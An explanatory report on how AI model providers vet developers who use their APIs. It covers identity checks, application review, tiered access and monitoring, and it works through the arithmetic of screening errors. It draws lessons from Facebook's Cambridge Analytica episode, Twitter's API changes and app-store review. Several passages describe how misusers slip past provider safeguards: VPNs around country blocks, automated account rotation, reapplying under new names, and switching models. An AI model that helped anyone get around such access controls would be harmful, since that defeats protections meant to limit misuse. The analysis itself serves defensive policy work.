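# Vetting developers who build on frontier model APIs

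## What providers can check, and how to judge a screen

A model API lets outside software send requests to an AI model running on another company's computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other makers of large models sell access this way, so a firm that wants to offer a tutoring app or a talking toy can rent the model and write the rest itself. The company that runs the model and sells access is the provider, and the firm that builds on it is a downstream developer. The person who uses the app or toy is an end user, who usually has no account with the provider.

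Vetting is how a provider decides which developers get access and on what terms. Providers vet because the same request can be harmless from one person and dangerous from another. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives the example of a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. It might come from a vaccine researcher, or from someone who wants a virus that evades the immune system and has split that project into small, dull-looking questions. A filter that uses only the text cannot reliably tell the two apart, and the person asking can invent helpful context, so some legitimate users get refusals and some dangerous ones get answers.

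In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's strategy against severe harm from AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues argue for vetting partly by comparing it with two alternatives. A provider could restrict a whole model to a small group, but everyone else would lose its harmless abilities too. It could try to remove the dangerous knowledge, but that might make the model useless to legitimate researchers. Vetting users and their purposes lets some people have the capability while exposing less of it to attackers. A permission check also adds a layer of protection that a simple jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's refusals) does not defeat. Their argument is qualitative, with no estimate of how many attackers such checks would stop, and they call access control in AI an emerging area.

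### The chain from provider to end user

A provider knows its direct customer's account details, billing information and traffic. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for up to 30 days to look for abuse. These may include prompts, responses and the results of safety classifiers, which are smaller automated systems that check requests and answers and block those that look harmful. But the provider doesn't see the finished product. Except for what it can learn from the prompts, it can't tell how the developer advertises the product or whether its users are nurses or children.

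Providers know even less about end users. OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, a guide for developers, recommends attaching a "safety identifier" to each request. This is a stable code for each end user, made by scrambling a username or email address so that OpenAI can tell users apart without learning who they are. OpenAI does not require the identifier, and Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* likewise leaves the choice to the developer. Both companies leave the job of knowing end users to developers. OpenAI suggests that developers make people log in, and adds that asking for a credit card or ID card lowers the risk further.

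If OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity above a set threshold and the developer has not supplied identifiers for individual users, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation's access to the models concerned, which affects all the developer's users. It may suspend only the user responsible if the developer has supplied identifiers.

Some customers ask providers to monitor them less. OpenAI lets approved customers keep their content out of its abuse logs under an arrangement called zero data retention. Those customers are then responsible for their own users' conduct. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw the arrangement for particular models and customers, and it has built a variant that continues automated safety checks without ordinary retention.

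Other companies can also sit between the provider and the developer. Vercel, which runs a gateway to several providers' models, lets developers send end-user identifiers through it. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells models from OpenAI and Anthropic through a service called Bedrock, where there has already been a dispute over who may look at the traffic. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that when customers first used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 through Bedrock, Anthropic retained their traffic for a time to detect misuse. The security researcher Chris Farris objected that Bedrock's entire value had been its neutrality between customers and model makers. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, undated but recent enough to cover Fable 5.1, describes a different arrangement. AWS keeps all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days, though some customers are exempt until the end of 2026. Its staff may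 review what the classifiers flag, and it shares none of the retained traffic with Anthropic. This partly addresses Farris's complaint, but Anthropic now depends on AWS to notice misuse of Fable on Bedrock.

### Four things to vet

The most familiar check is know-your-customer (KYC), in which a seller confirms a customer's identity, and often who owns it and what it does, before serving it. Banks are legally required to do this. Shah and colleagues suggest that AI developers do something similar for anyone seeking a dual-use capability by asking for government ID, searching terrorist lists and press reports, and reviewing the applicant's past queries. For riskier corporate customers, they point to the banks' practice of obtaining a full list of the people who ultimately own the business, because a respectable company can have a concealed owner.

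Application review examines a particular product or use before or after it goes live. It helps a provider find out what a customer plans to build, which a passport check does not show. Shah and colleagues propose that the provider write a policy on acceptable uses and then ask customers for a statement of intended use, much as scientists doing dual-use research submit their protocols for approval. In *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell (2023) make the same distinction between "user restrictions", which limit who has access, and "usage restrictions", which limit what anyone can do with that access.

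Providers can also check whether a customer qualifies for a sensitive capability. Under tiered access, a provider gives stronger capabilities or lighter safeguards only to customers who pass stricter checks. Wybitul sketches how this could work in pathogen biology: basic knowledge stays open, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR require proof of identity, and questions about viral surface proteins require a biosafety certificate. Existing services could verify identity for under $2 a user. Requiring certificates is harder because not every country issues them, and a strict rule would shut out legitimate scientists in those that don't. Providers now run trusted access programmes in both cybersecurity and biology, which let vetted customers use a model for sensitive work that the provider blocks for everyone else. Deciding who belongs in which tier is slow work. *Asymmetry by Design*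 (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, still listed specific KYC criteria for each group as a task for future research.

Finally, providers can check how developers behave after approval. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) proposed that providers search customers' usage patterns for signs of misuse, when the services on offer were things like facial recognition and translation. According to OpenAI's undated guide *Safety checks*, the company sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. An organisation that repeatedly crosses the high thresholds gets an error and a warning email, and if the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it loses access to the model. For a single end user, OpenAI may first hold back an answer while it runs more checks, and in a high-confidence case it blocks that user's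 identifier. OpenAI says it currently has no way to unblock an identifier, so mistakenly blocking an end user is rather serious.

### Three ways a screen fails

Sometimes a bad actor simply passes. OpenAI does not offer its models in China, yet in a case study from June 2026 OpenAI (2026) described banning a cluster of ChatGPT accounts, probably run from China, whose operators had got past the country block with VPNs, services that disguise a user's location. Others work in bulk. Google Cloud describes threat actors who register accounts automatically, exploit free trials and rotate through accounts to get anonymous access to premium models. (Much of the public evidence on evasion concerns consumer chat accounts like those in the OpenAI case, so it transfers to API customers only loosely.)

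In other cases, the customer applied honestly and changed its use after the provider approved it. A company may replace its tutoring app with a riskier product, or be sold to new owners who inherit the approved account. No check at sign-up can catch this, because the change comes later. Shah and colleagues therefore want providers to keep comparing a customer's queries with its stated purpose, and to watch, as banks do, for sudden jumps in volume, connections from high-risk countries, and changes in account ownership.

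Even when a customer behaves as promised, other people can gain access to the model through its account. A developer's software identifies itself with an API key, a secret string of characters, and a thief who copies the key can send requests in the developer's name. A reseller, an intermediary that sells access with or without the provider's permission, gives access to people the provider has never vetted. Every product with an open text box also gives its end users some of the model's abilities, by design. OpenAI warns developers that blocking a user achieves little if that user can open a new account with the developer.

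### Catch rates, false refusals and base rates

The catch rate is the share of would-be misusers that a screen stops. A false refusal occurs when the screen turns away a legitimate applicant or request, and the false-refusal rate is the share of legitimate applicants turned away. The base rate is the share of misusers among everyone screened.

The numbers providers publish don't supply any of these. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports 11.4 million banned accounts across all its products for January to June 2026, with 398,000 appeals and 42,000 bans overturned. The overturned bans are about 0.4% of the total, but that isn't the error rate, because only people who appeal can have a ban overturned, and a small business that can't face the paperwork may not appeal. Calculating a false-refusal rate would also require the number of legitimate accounts as the denominator, and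 calculating a catch rate would require a count of the misusers Anthropic never noticed. Anthropic had reported 1.45 million bans for the previous half-year. The nearly eightfold rise could reflect more misuse, stricter detection, or a few operations opening thousands of accounts.

When the base rate of misuse is low, even a screen that seems accurate can refuse mostly legitimate applicants. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 100,000 developers apply and 100 of them, or 0.1%, are misusers. A screen that stops 80% of the misusers and wrongly refuses 2% of everyone else would stop 80 misusers and turn away 1,998 legitimate applicants, so under 4% of its 2,078 refusals would be correct.

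With catch rate *c*, false-refusal rate *f* and base rate *b*, the share of refusals that are correct is *cb* / (*cb* + *f*(1 − *b*)). Changing one thing at a time gives:

| Illustrative screen | Misusers stopped | Legitimate applicants refused | Refusals that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100,000 applicants, as above | 80 | 1,998 | 3.8% |
| Same, but it catches every misuser | 100 | 1,998 | 4.8% |
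| Same as the first row, but false refusals fall to 0.2% | 80 | about 200 | 29% |
| Only 2,000 high-risk applicants, 60 of them misusers | 48 | about 39 | 55% |

Perfect detection barely changes the last column, because almost everyone the screen refuses is legitimate. The classic treatment of this problem is the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), which covers the screening of staff in US security agencies. If 20 of 10,000 employees were serious violators, a test that caught 16 of them would also flag about 1,600 innocent colleagues, and the polygraph is likely to be less accurate than that. The council calculated that if a weaker test were used on criminal suspects, half of them guilty, about 81% of the people it marked as deceptive would be guilty. If only one person in a thousand were an offender, the same test's figure would be about 0.4%.

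Whether a screen is worth having also depends on the harm it prevents and what happens to the developers it refuses. Wrongly refusing 25 developers for each misuser stopped is unreasonable if the misuser wanted to write spam, but may be justified if the misuser wanted a pathogen. Anderljung and Hazell call this balance the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, and defend restrictions on capabilities when the potential harm is high, other measures fall short and the provider can aim the restriction narrowly. If refusal means asking 1,998 firms for one more document, it is a nuisance, but cutting them off with no appeal could put some of them out of business.

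With the narrow check in the table's bottom row, most refusals are now correct, and 98,000 applicants are never screened. But 40 of the misusers aren't screened either, so the catch rate across the whole population drops from 80% to 48%. The narrow check is better only if the unscreened misusers can do little harm, which depends on whether the provider screens for access to the right capabilities.

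Biology may be a favourable case for screening. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85% of queries, and notes that one existing set of safety classifiers wrongly refuses about 0.5%. Wybitul also distinguishes between checks on requests a provider already refuses and checks on requests it currently answers. The first kind leaves legitimate users no worse off, because they can still accept the refusal, while the second adds a new burden. The first kind is therefore much easier to defend, provided the checks are strict enough that few attackers pass them.

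### Displacement

Many misusers won't give up when a screen refuses them, and the arithmetic so far doesn't account for this. Displacement is misuse that a screen moves to another account or model without preventing it.

Suppose each misuser refused by the same illustrative screen reapplies up to twice, under a new name each time, and every attempt has the same 80% chance of refusal. Of the 100 misusers, 20 get in on the first attempt, 16 on the second and about 13 on the third, which leaves only about 51 outside. The provider's records would show about 195 correct refusals instead of 80, so a provider that counts accounts rather than people would mistake this for progress. Real attempts are not independent. A misuser who works out why the first application failed will do better on the next, and a provider that can link the two applications will stop more repeat applicants.

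A large part of the case for checking identity is that it helps providers link repeated attempts by the same person. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that KYC deters some misusers from trying and makes a ban harder to escape, because anyone who loses access must pass identity verification again to regain it. A passport is harder to replace than an email address, though a borrowed or forged one may work. A screen's catch rate doesn't count misusers who were deterred from applying.

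Identity checks at one provider don't stop a refused developer from using another provider's model. If 40 of the 80 misusers in the example switch to a rival's model, the provider's catch rate is still 80%, but the screen has kept at most 40 people from misusing AI. Refused developers may also turn to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run without an account.

There is good evidence that misusers can turn to other models. OpenAI (2025), which had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, reported that the actors it banned increasingly seemed to use several models, and that one operation, probably Russian, had returned after an earlier ban. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed it had disrupted the same actor Anthropic had recently flagged, and that another group used ChatGPT to refine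 phishing tools it meant to run on a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) again describes actors using different models at different points in their work. These cases don't show that bans made anyone switch models, since some of the actors were already using several. The protection a ban gives therefore depends on how much worse the remaining models are for the job.

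Customers with honest purposes who are refused can also go to another provider, so a false refusal does less harm where a comparable model is on sale. This option helps least with the most sensitive capabilities, if every provider that offers them asks for the same credentials.

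## Facebook and Twitter: opening and closing the developer interface

Social platforms had to decide how far to trust outside developers well before anyone sold access to a large language model. They gave developers personal data rather than a model's answers, but they faced much the same choice between checking developers before granting access and dealing with problems afterwards. Facebook began with the second approach and added a review in 2014. The best-known misuse of its data, by the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, mostly took place after Facebook refused a request from the developer responsible.

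### What an app could collect about a user's friends

In April 2010 Facebook launched the first version of its Graph API, the interface through which outside apps requested user data. Anyone who installed an app saw a screen asking for permission. Facebook then sent the developer data about that person's friends too, without asking the friends. Developers could collect 30 kinds of information about each friend, including birthdays, photos, work history and relationship details, according to the US Department of Justice's *Complaint for Civil Penalties, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2019), filed on behalf of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator. Friends could opt out, but the setting was on a page about apps, away from the main privacy settings, and very few people used it.

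Facebook's policies prohibited developers from selling this data or passing it to data brokers, and developers ticked a box to agree. An automated tool checked that each app had a working link to a privacy policy, but Facebook did not check what the policy said. The platform had more than 36 million apps in 2012, too many for anyone to read every policy.

By August 2013 Facebook had decided to end access to friends' data. An internal audit the next month found that one app had made more than 450 million requests for data, about 33 times its number of monthly users. "We are giving out a lot here for no obvious reason," one employee wrote.

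Facebook announced the change on April 30, 2014. The second version of the Graph API did not offer detailed data about friends who hadn't installed the app, and Facebook began reviewing any app that wanted more than a user's public profile, email address and list of friends who also used it. Facebook (2018) told two German parliamentary committees that its reviewers checked that each permission improved the user's experience and that the data related to something in the app. New apps had to follow the rules immediately, but existing apps could keep collecting friends' data for another year. Facebook told developers about the extra year but did not tell users.

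### The personality quiz

Aleksandr Kogan, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, created a Facebook app in November 2013 called the CPW Lab App after his laboratory. Its terms of service described an academic purpose, and he was already working with Facebook on research into friendship and emotion. In early 2014 he met Christopher Wylie, who represented SCL Elections, a British company affiliated with Cambridge Analytica. The firm wanted to target election advertising to voters' personalities. Other Cambridge researchers had found that they could predict people's personality test scores from the Facebook pages those people had "liked".

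The FTC alleged in *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019) that Kogan was an appealing partner because his existing app could keep collecting friends' data until 2015, whereas a new app would have had no access to it.

Kogan also applied to move his app to the new version early, using his university credentials and saying he wanted the data for research. Facebook refused on May 7, 2014, but left his old permissions in place for another year. These details come from *Investigation into data analytics for political purposes update*, an interim report by the UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The ICO had evidence suggesting Kogan was already in contact with SCL when he applied, and it thought Facebook might have missed an opportunity.

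Three weeks after the refusal, Kogan registered a company, Global Science Research (GSR), which signed a contract with SCL on June 4. GSR then renamed the app and replaced its terms. According to *Testimony of Dr. Aleksandr Kogan* (Kogan, 2018), Wylie supplied the new terms, which dropped all mention of academic use and let GSR sell or transfer people's data for any purpose. Facebook's login screen linked to them. A British MP later asked Facebook's chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, whether the company had read the app's terms before allowing it on the platform, and he said it had not read all of them (Bangor Daily News, *Facebook didn't read the terms and conditions for the app*, 2018). This seems to me the most damning detail in the case, because the new terms openly claimed a right that Facebook's policy denied to every developer.

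Over the summer of 2014, the survey company Qualtrics recruited Americans to take the quiz for a few dollars each. About half at first refused to give the app their Facebook data. GSR and Cambridge Analytica then added a promise that the app would not download names or other identifying information. According to the FTC, the promise was false because the app collected each participant's Facebook user ID.

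Kogan used the participants' quiz answers and likes to work out which likes went with which traits. He could then use likes alone to score their friends, who had not taken the quiz, and match the scores to voter records. The FTC counted 250,000 to 270,000 participants in the United States and 50 to 65 million friends. The ICO's worldwide figures were about 320,000 participants and, using Facebook's estimate, up to 87 million people affected, or roughly 270 for each participant. That estimate is probably too high, because Facebook had not kept records of when people installed the app and so counted anyone who might have been a participant's friend at any point. Facebook used the same method for Germany and counted 65 installations and 309,815 other people there who may have been affected.

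### Where the data went

Cambridge Analytica first received personality scores matched to voters in 11 states. Under a second agreement in January 2015, the firm paid GSR £200,000, and Kogan handed over names, birthdays, locations and some likes for about 30 million people across all 50 states. He finished by the end of May 2015, according to the SEC (2019), the US financial regulator, which sued Facebook for misleading investors about the affair. Kogan had also given data on about 30 million users to another business, which the SEC identified only as "Company A".

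Facebook learned of the transfers when the Guardian contacted it before publishing its story on December 11, 2015. Within days, both Kogan and Cambridge Analytica confirmed that Kogan had given the firm personality scores. Facebook told both to delete what they had. In June 2016 Kogan signed a certificate of deletion, admitting in it that he had also passed on the underlying Facebook data. Cambridge Analytica did not sign its own certificate until April 2017.

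Wylie took the story to the press in March 2018, and the new reports suggested that Cambridge Analytica had not deleted everything. The ICO searched the firm's offices that month. The ICO reported in *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) that employees had confirmed some deletion, but that models built from the Facebook data might have survived. Even with the seized servers, the ICO (2020) could not always tell whether a dataset had come from Kogan's app.

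People still disagree about how much the data helped anyone's campaign, though users lost privacy either way. The SEC alleged that Cambridge Analytica used the scores to target advertisements. Kogan, who had an obvious interest in playing the project down, told the US Senate that there was almost no chance the scores had been useful, and that Facebook's ordinary advertising tools worked better.

### How Facebook enforced its rules

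Because Facebook checked developers so little at the start, it relied on punishing those who broke its policies. The Department of Justice alleged that the punishments varied with what a developer was worth to the company. In 2013 Facebook considered cutting off apps that spent less than $250,000 on mobile advertising, while asking bigger spenders only to confirm that they needed the data. Access to friends' data supposedly ended in April 2015, but Facebook privately kept it open for more than two dozen developers, in a few cases until June 2018.

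Facebook settled, so no court tested these allegations. The FTC (2019) announced a $5 billion penalty and new privacy restrictions. Under the settlement, Facebook must cut off developers who fail to certify that they follow its policies or fail to justify their need for particular data. In the UK, the ICO fined Facebook £500,000, the legal maximum at the time, partly for failing to make suitable checks on apps and developers. Facebook agreed to pay in October 2019 without admitting liability, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *UK ICO Imposes Maximum Fine on Facebook for Compromising User Data*.

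In March 2018 Facebook also began to investigate every app that had access to large amounts of data before the 2014 changes. That June, Facebook (2018) told the US Senate that it had examined thousands of apps and suspended around 200, which belonged to a handful of developers including Kogan. Many appeared to be unreleased test versions. By September 2019 Facebook reported that it had examined millions of apps and suspended tens of thousands, from about 400 developers. These developers had dozens of suspended apps each on average, so there were far fewer suspected misusers than suspended apps. Facebook said that it had suspended many of the apps because their developers did not answer its questions.

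The audit can't provide a catch rate either. According to the Department of Justice, Facebook had no organised way of tracking the data it released, and could not establish where most of it had gone or how developers had used it.

### What permission review did to other developers

Review was quick at first. Manole (2014) reported in *An Update on Login Review* that Facebook had reviewed over 25,000 apps in six months, with an average wait of under a day, excluding weekends. The average number of permissions an app requested fell from five to two. This reduction may have been the review's most useful effect, since an app can't leak data it never receives, whatever its developer intends.

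Facebook rejected more than half of the apps submitted between April 2014 and April 2018. The Register's *You've been Zucked* (2018) put the number at about 299,000. That figure doesn't measure how many misusers Facebook stopped. Manole's advice on the most common reasons for rejection was mostly about apps that crashed, logins that didn't work and instructions that reviewers couldn't follow, though one item concerned asking for the wrong permissions. In a related review, for Facebook's App Center, approvals rose by about 20% within weeks after the company changed its image requirements. The 299,000 figure doesn't measure false refusals either, because many rejected developers presumably fixed the problem and applied again.

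The burden on developers grew after the scandal. Existing apps had to reapply for many of their permissions by August 1, 2018, and Facebook's *App Review Deadlines Approaching* (2018) reported that reviews for its Login, Pages and Groups interfaces took seven weeks on average. Reviews of Messenger bots took three business days. The seven weeks included business verification, for which Facebook accepted documents such as utility bills, business licences and tax numbers. Facebook also required a contract for certain permissions. Honest developers now waited about 50 times as long as in 2014, and a hobbyist without a registered business may have had no documents to send.

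### Would an earlier review have prevented the harm?

If Facebook had reviewed Kogan's app when he created it in 2013, it would probably have approved it, because he had a real university post, an academic purpose and an existing collaboration with Facebook. His plans later became commercial, and the 2013 approval would have carried over to the new project unless someone reviewed the app again.

By December 2015 it was too late for any review. Facebook could remove the app, but the data was on other people's computers, and the company had only their promise to delete it.

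However, most of the data had not yet left Facebook when the company refused Kogan in May 2014. He had not yet founded GSR or signed the contract with SCL, and the ICO found that his app collected most of its data during the transition year. If Facebook had also ended his old permissions when it refused him, it would have prevented most of the harm, even without discovering his dealings with SCL. The new interface withheld friends' data from every developer, including those who passed review, so moving his app to it would have left him with data on about 320,000 participants instead of up to 87 million people.

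A second review when the app changed its terms might also have worked. Facebook could not have read the terms of 36 million apps, but checking those with the most sensitive access looks feasible, at least in hindsight. In 2014 only about 13,000 apps a day were requesting friends' data, and Facebook's reviewers checked 25,000 apps in their first six months.

AI providers have one advantage that Facebook lacked, because a developer who loses access to a model API can't go on using the model. But answers already delivered are as hard to recall as Kogan's data, so a ban comes too late if a single answer is enough to do the damage. Providers that introduce stricter checks could also repeat the problem of Facebook's transition year if they exempt existing customers, because the old access would stay open to anyone who already has an account or can find a partner who does.

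### Twitter: from applications to prices

Twitter introduced its own developer review in July 2018. Anyone seeking new access to its API had to apply for a developer account and explain what they planned to build, while developers with existing apps did not have to apply immediately. Twitter announced at the same time that it had removed more than 143,000 apps for breaking its rules between April and June. Because those removals came before the application process, they indicate how much misuse Twitter could find among apps already running, rather than how much the new review caught.

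Twitter relaxed its approach in 2021. It gave approved academic researchers free access to up to 10 million posts a month, and later that year it gave basic access to anyone who signed up, with no application.

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, and in February 2023 the company announced that it would end free access to its API. Musk argued that scammers were abusing the free API because it required neither payment nor verification, and that charging about $100 a month and checking identities would greatly reduce the problem. A fee can deter someone who needs thousands of accounts, since they would have to pay it for each one. But the March price list kept a free tier for posting, which is what spam bots do, and charged for reading. Limited read access cost $100 a month, and Wired reported that high-volume access started at $42,000 a month.

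Twitter charged $1,200 a year to a hobbyist whose app needed to read posts, and about $504,000 to a business that needed them in bulk. Pricing excludes developers who can't pay, whatever their purpose. Cambridge Analytica and SCL spent more than $500,000 on Kogan's project, according to the FTC, so a customer like them could have afforded roughly a year of bulk access.

Most academic researchers could not afford paid access, and Twitter ended its free academic programme even for those it had already vetted. In September 2023 the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, which campaigns for access to platform data, surveyed 167 academic and civil-society researchers. Reuters reported that 30 of their projects had been cancelled, 47 had stalled and 27 had moved to other platforms because of Twitter's new restrictions. Another 47 were continuing, some with little prospect of fresh data.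 Researchers who had lost access were probably more likely to respond, so the survey can't be used to estimate the share of all Twitter research that stopped. It does provide a count of legitimate projects that an access rule ended or delayed, and Facebook never published such a count for its own review.

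## Apple's and Google's app stores: reviewing software and its makers

Facebook had no procedure for re-reviewing Kogan's quiz after he changed its terms. App stores require developers to submit every update for review, as well as the first version. Apple and Google, which run the main stores for iPhone and Android apps, also vet the developers themselves, and both publish yearly figures on what they rejected. Those figures leave out whatever got through. Better evidence of what got through comes from a lawsuit against Apple and from researchers who recorded which apps reached millions of Android phones.

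### From enrolment to appeal

A developer who wants to distribute iPhone apps first enrols with Apple, which looks for signs of fraud. Apple then issues a certificate, and the developer uses it to sign each app. The signature lets Apple trace a harmful app to an account and keep out code from unknown developers.

Each submission then goes through automated tools and a human reviewer. The tools look for known malware, compare the app with others to find copies, and flag suspicious changes in updates. The reviewer checks that the app matches its description and requests only the access it plausibly needs. PC Gamer's *Apple employs 500 people to check every single App Store submission manually* gives the example of a calculator that requests camera access, which a person would immediately find odd and a scanner might miss. The phone's own protections don't help much against apps that deceive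 the user. The operating system requires the user's permission before an app can open the photo library, but a fake dating app can persuade the user to grant it.

After release, Apple can still remove an app or close the developer's account, and the developer can appeal.

Google follows a similar sequence. In its report on 2025, Google (2026) described using AI to scan for harmful apps. According to a longer version of the report, Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes, uses generative AI to help human reviewers find malicious patterns, and rechecks apps after publication. Developers can run some checks before submitting, such as one for broken privacy policy links. Unlike Apple, Google has long let people install apps from other stores or directly from the web, so its built-in scanner, Play Protect, also examines apps from outside its store.

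### What the 2025 figures count

Most of the numbers below come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report*. The figure for refused enrolments is from Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).

| Apple's App Store, 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Developer enrolments refused | over 138,000 |
| Submissions reviewed | 9,100,620 |
| Submissions rejected | 2,093,244 |
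| Submissions approved after a rejection | 387,087 |
| Apps removed | 166,899 |
| Appeals against removal | 26,305 |
| Apps restored on appeal | 423 |
| Developer accounts terminated | 193,035 |
| Appeals against termination | 10,127 |
| Accounts restored on appeal | 499 |

Apple rejected 23% of submissions. This figure doesn't measure the share of harmful apps that Apple caught, and most of the rejected apps probably weren't harmful. About 65% of the rejected submissions broke Apple's performance rules, which cover problems like crashes and unfinished features, while 7% broke its safety rules. A submission can break several rules, and some dishonest apps fall under other headings. Apple counted over 371,000 submissions that were spam, copied other apps or misled users. A developer who keeps resubmitting the same broken app also adds a rejection each time.

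The 387,087 submissions that Apple approved after a rejection are hard to interpret. Some developers will have fixed a real fault, others will have persuaded Apple that the rejection was a mistake, and a few may have learned what to hide from reviewers.

Removal counts don't measure harm either. Apple attributes 90,608 removals to fraud, but another 72,271 came from a clean-up of outdated apps. The same is true of Google Play's removals. *Identifying Suspected Mislabeled Apps in Google Play Application Removal Prediction* (2026) uses sets of removed apps that two outside security tools also considered risky. The set contains 62,093 apps if one antivirus engine is enough to confirm an app as harmful, but only 19,027 if five engines must agree.

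In 2025, Apple refused 138,000 developer enrolments and closed 193,000 developer accounts that it had previously approved, nearly all of them for fraud. It therefore stopped about 42% of the roughly 331,000 suspect applications and accounts it identified that year at enrolment. The share is only a rough guide, since some of the closed accounts date from earlier years, but many fraudulent developers evidently get past the entry check.

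Google blocked 1.75 million apps that broke its policies in 2025 and banned more than 80,000 developer accounts. According to Mobile Marketing Reads' *Google blocked 1.75 million policy-violating apps and banned 80,000 developers*, it blocked 2.36 million apps and banned 158,000 accounts in 2024, and blocked 2.28 million apps and banned 333,000 accounts in 2023. Google takes the decline as a sign that its defences deter bad actors. That may be right, but the numbers would also fall if its filters were missing more violations.

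Apple's rejection rate has fallen. AppleInsider's *First look at App Store human review station on display* puts it at 33% to 36% for 2017 to 2019, when developers submitted around 5 million apps and updates a year, and at about 40% for 2020. By 2025, submissions had nearly doubled and the rate was 23%. Developers may have got better at following the rules, or Apple may have become more lenient.

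### What came out in court

Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, sued Apple in August 2020 after Apple banned it from the App Store. At the trial in May 2021, Apple's head of app review, Trystan Kosmynka, had to explain how the process worked and where it had failed.

Apple had about 500 reviewers, and a person looked at every app. With 5 million submissions a year and 250 working days, each reviewer would handle an average of 40 submissions a day, or one every 12 minutes. Kosmynka testified that some reviews took hours and others up to a minute, and about 60% were of updates. At the 2025 volume, the same number of reviewers would have under seven minutes for each submission, though Apple may well have hired more people, and it now relies more on software.

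Epic's lawyer went through apps that should have failed review. Courthouse News reported that one was a game with a review calling it the best school-shooting game in the store. Kosmynka had written in an email, "I'm dumbfounded with how this could be missed." Another app involved shooting cannons at protesters. Kosmynka told the court that his team caught the vast majority of problems and missed "a small fraction". The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, gave the examples little weight because they couldn't show how many more such apps there would be without review. She also observed that a rejection rate doesn't measure an error rate, since reviewers can approve or reject an app for good or bad reasons.

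The trial's one estimate of the error rate came from Phillip Shoemaker, Apple's former head of app review, who testified that it had been around 15% in 2015. The judge considered that relatively small, but its significance depends heavily on what the 15% refers to. If it meant 15% of all decisions, then at 5 million submissions a year Apple would be making 750,000 mistakes, and the figure wouldn't distinguish between approved scams and rejected legitimate apps.

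Epic's court filings quoted the view of Apple's own anti-fraud engineers that the review process was a "rate limiting service and nothing more", meaning that human reviewers slowed attackers down without really stopping them. The judge concluded that human review did make iPhones safer, mainly by catching malware that poses as something useful, but that Apple had limited ability to stop apps that change their behaviour after approval.

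### What reached people's phones

The best way to find out what a store misses is to check which apps are on people's phones. In *How Did That Get In My Phone?*, Kotzias, Caballero and Bilge (2020) used records from June to September 2019 covering 12 million Android devices and 7.9 million different apps. The devices' owners ran a security company's app and had agreed to share data. For most apps, Android stores the name of the program that installed them, so the researchers could trace where those apps came from.

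They counted an app as unwanted if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. This broad category includes ransomware and banking trojans but also software that shows aggressive advertising. By this measure, 18% of the devices encountered at least one unwanted app in four months.

| Where the app came from | Share of all installs | Share of unwanted installs | Share of its app files that were unwanted |
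|---|---|---|---|
| Google Play | 87.2% | 67.5% | 0.6% |
| Other app stores | 5.7% | 10.4% | 3.2% |
| Backups and copies from an old phone | 2.0% | 4.8% | 0.9% |
| Package installers, mostly manual installs | 0.7% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Phone makers' and carriers' own software | 0.4% | 6.0% | 1.2% |
| Web browsers | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3.8% |

An app file from another store was about five times as likely to be unwanted as one from Google Play, but Google Play delivered two thirds of unwanted installs because it delivered nearly all installs. A store that screens fairly well can therefore remain the main way harmful apps reach users if it serves almost everyone.

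Rates at the other stores varied widely. Amazon's was 0.7%, almost as low as Google's, while Huawei's was 11.7% and the Iranian store Bazaar's was 10.5%. Kotzias and colleagues take Google Play's low rate as evidence that its vetting works. It probably does, but they didn't know how many unwanted apps developers had submitted to each store, so they couldn't calculate what share the vetting caught. Stores also attract different developers and users, which could affect their rates. The researchers had antivirus results for only 13% of the app files and counted the rest as harmless, so the true rates are presumably higher.

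How long a harmful app stays available matters too. Shen, Vervier and Stringhini (2021), in *A Large-scale Temporal Measurement of Android Malicious Apps*, followed 11.7 million devices from January 2019 to February 2020. They estimated how long each harmful file was available in a store from the first and last dates on which any of these devices installed it from there. The average was 77 days on Google Play and 34 days on other stores. The method could explain part of the difference, since a larger store has more customers in the sample and so a better chance that one of them installs the file late. Google may also give developers longer to remove an offending component.

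Harmful apps that changed type lasted even longer. Shen and colleagues found 1,349 apps on Google Play whose successive versions belonged to different families of harmful software. These lasted 250 days on average, partly because each had about six versions, and several versions naturally span more time than one. The study also found about 3,500 harmful apps that moved between stores. One began in the store of the phone maker Oppo. Five days after its last recorded install there, it appeared in the store of another phone maker, Vivo. It then spent nearly five months on Google Play, where it reached 215 of the devices in the study. API customers refused by one provider could also try moving to another. Shen and colleagues recommend that stores cooperate on removals.

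Both studies predate the current use of AI in review, so their percentages may no longer hold.

### What review costs honest developers

App review usually causes only short delays. At the time of the trial, Apple aimed to finish half of its reviews within 24 hours and 90% within 48, and it claimed to complete 96% within 24. Testimony from the head of Down Dog, which makes yoga apps, suggested that these statistics made Apple's reviews look better than they were. Even so, they were far quicker than Facebook's permission reviews, which averaged seven weeks in 2018.

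Many rejections are also for minor problems that a developer can fix before resubmitting. According to Apple's internal documents, 14% of rejections were for missing information and about 10% were for bugs. That may be why developers appealed fewer than 1% of rejections, a figure reported by AppleInsider.

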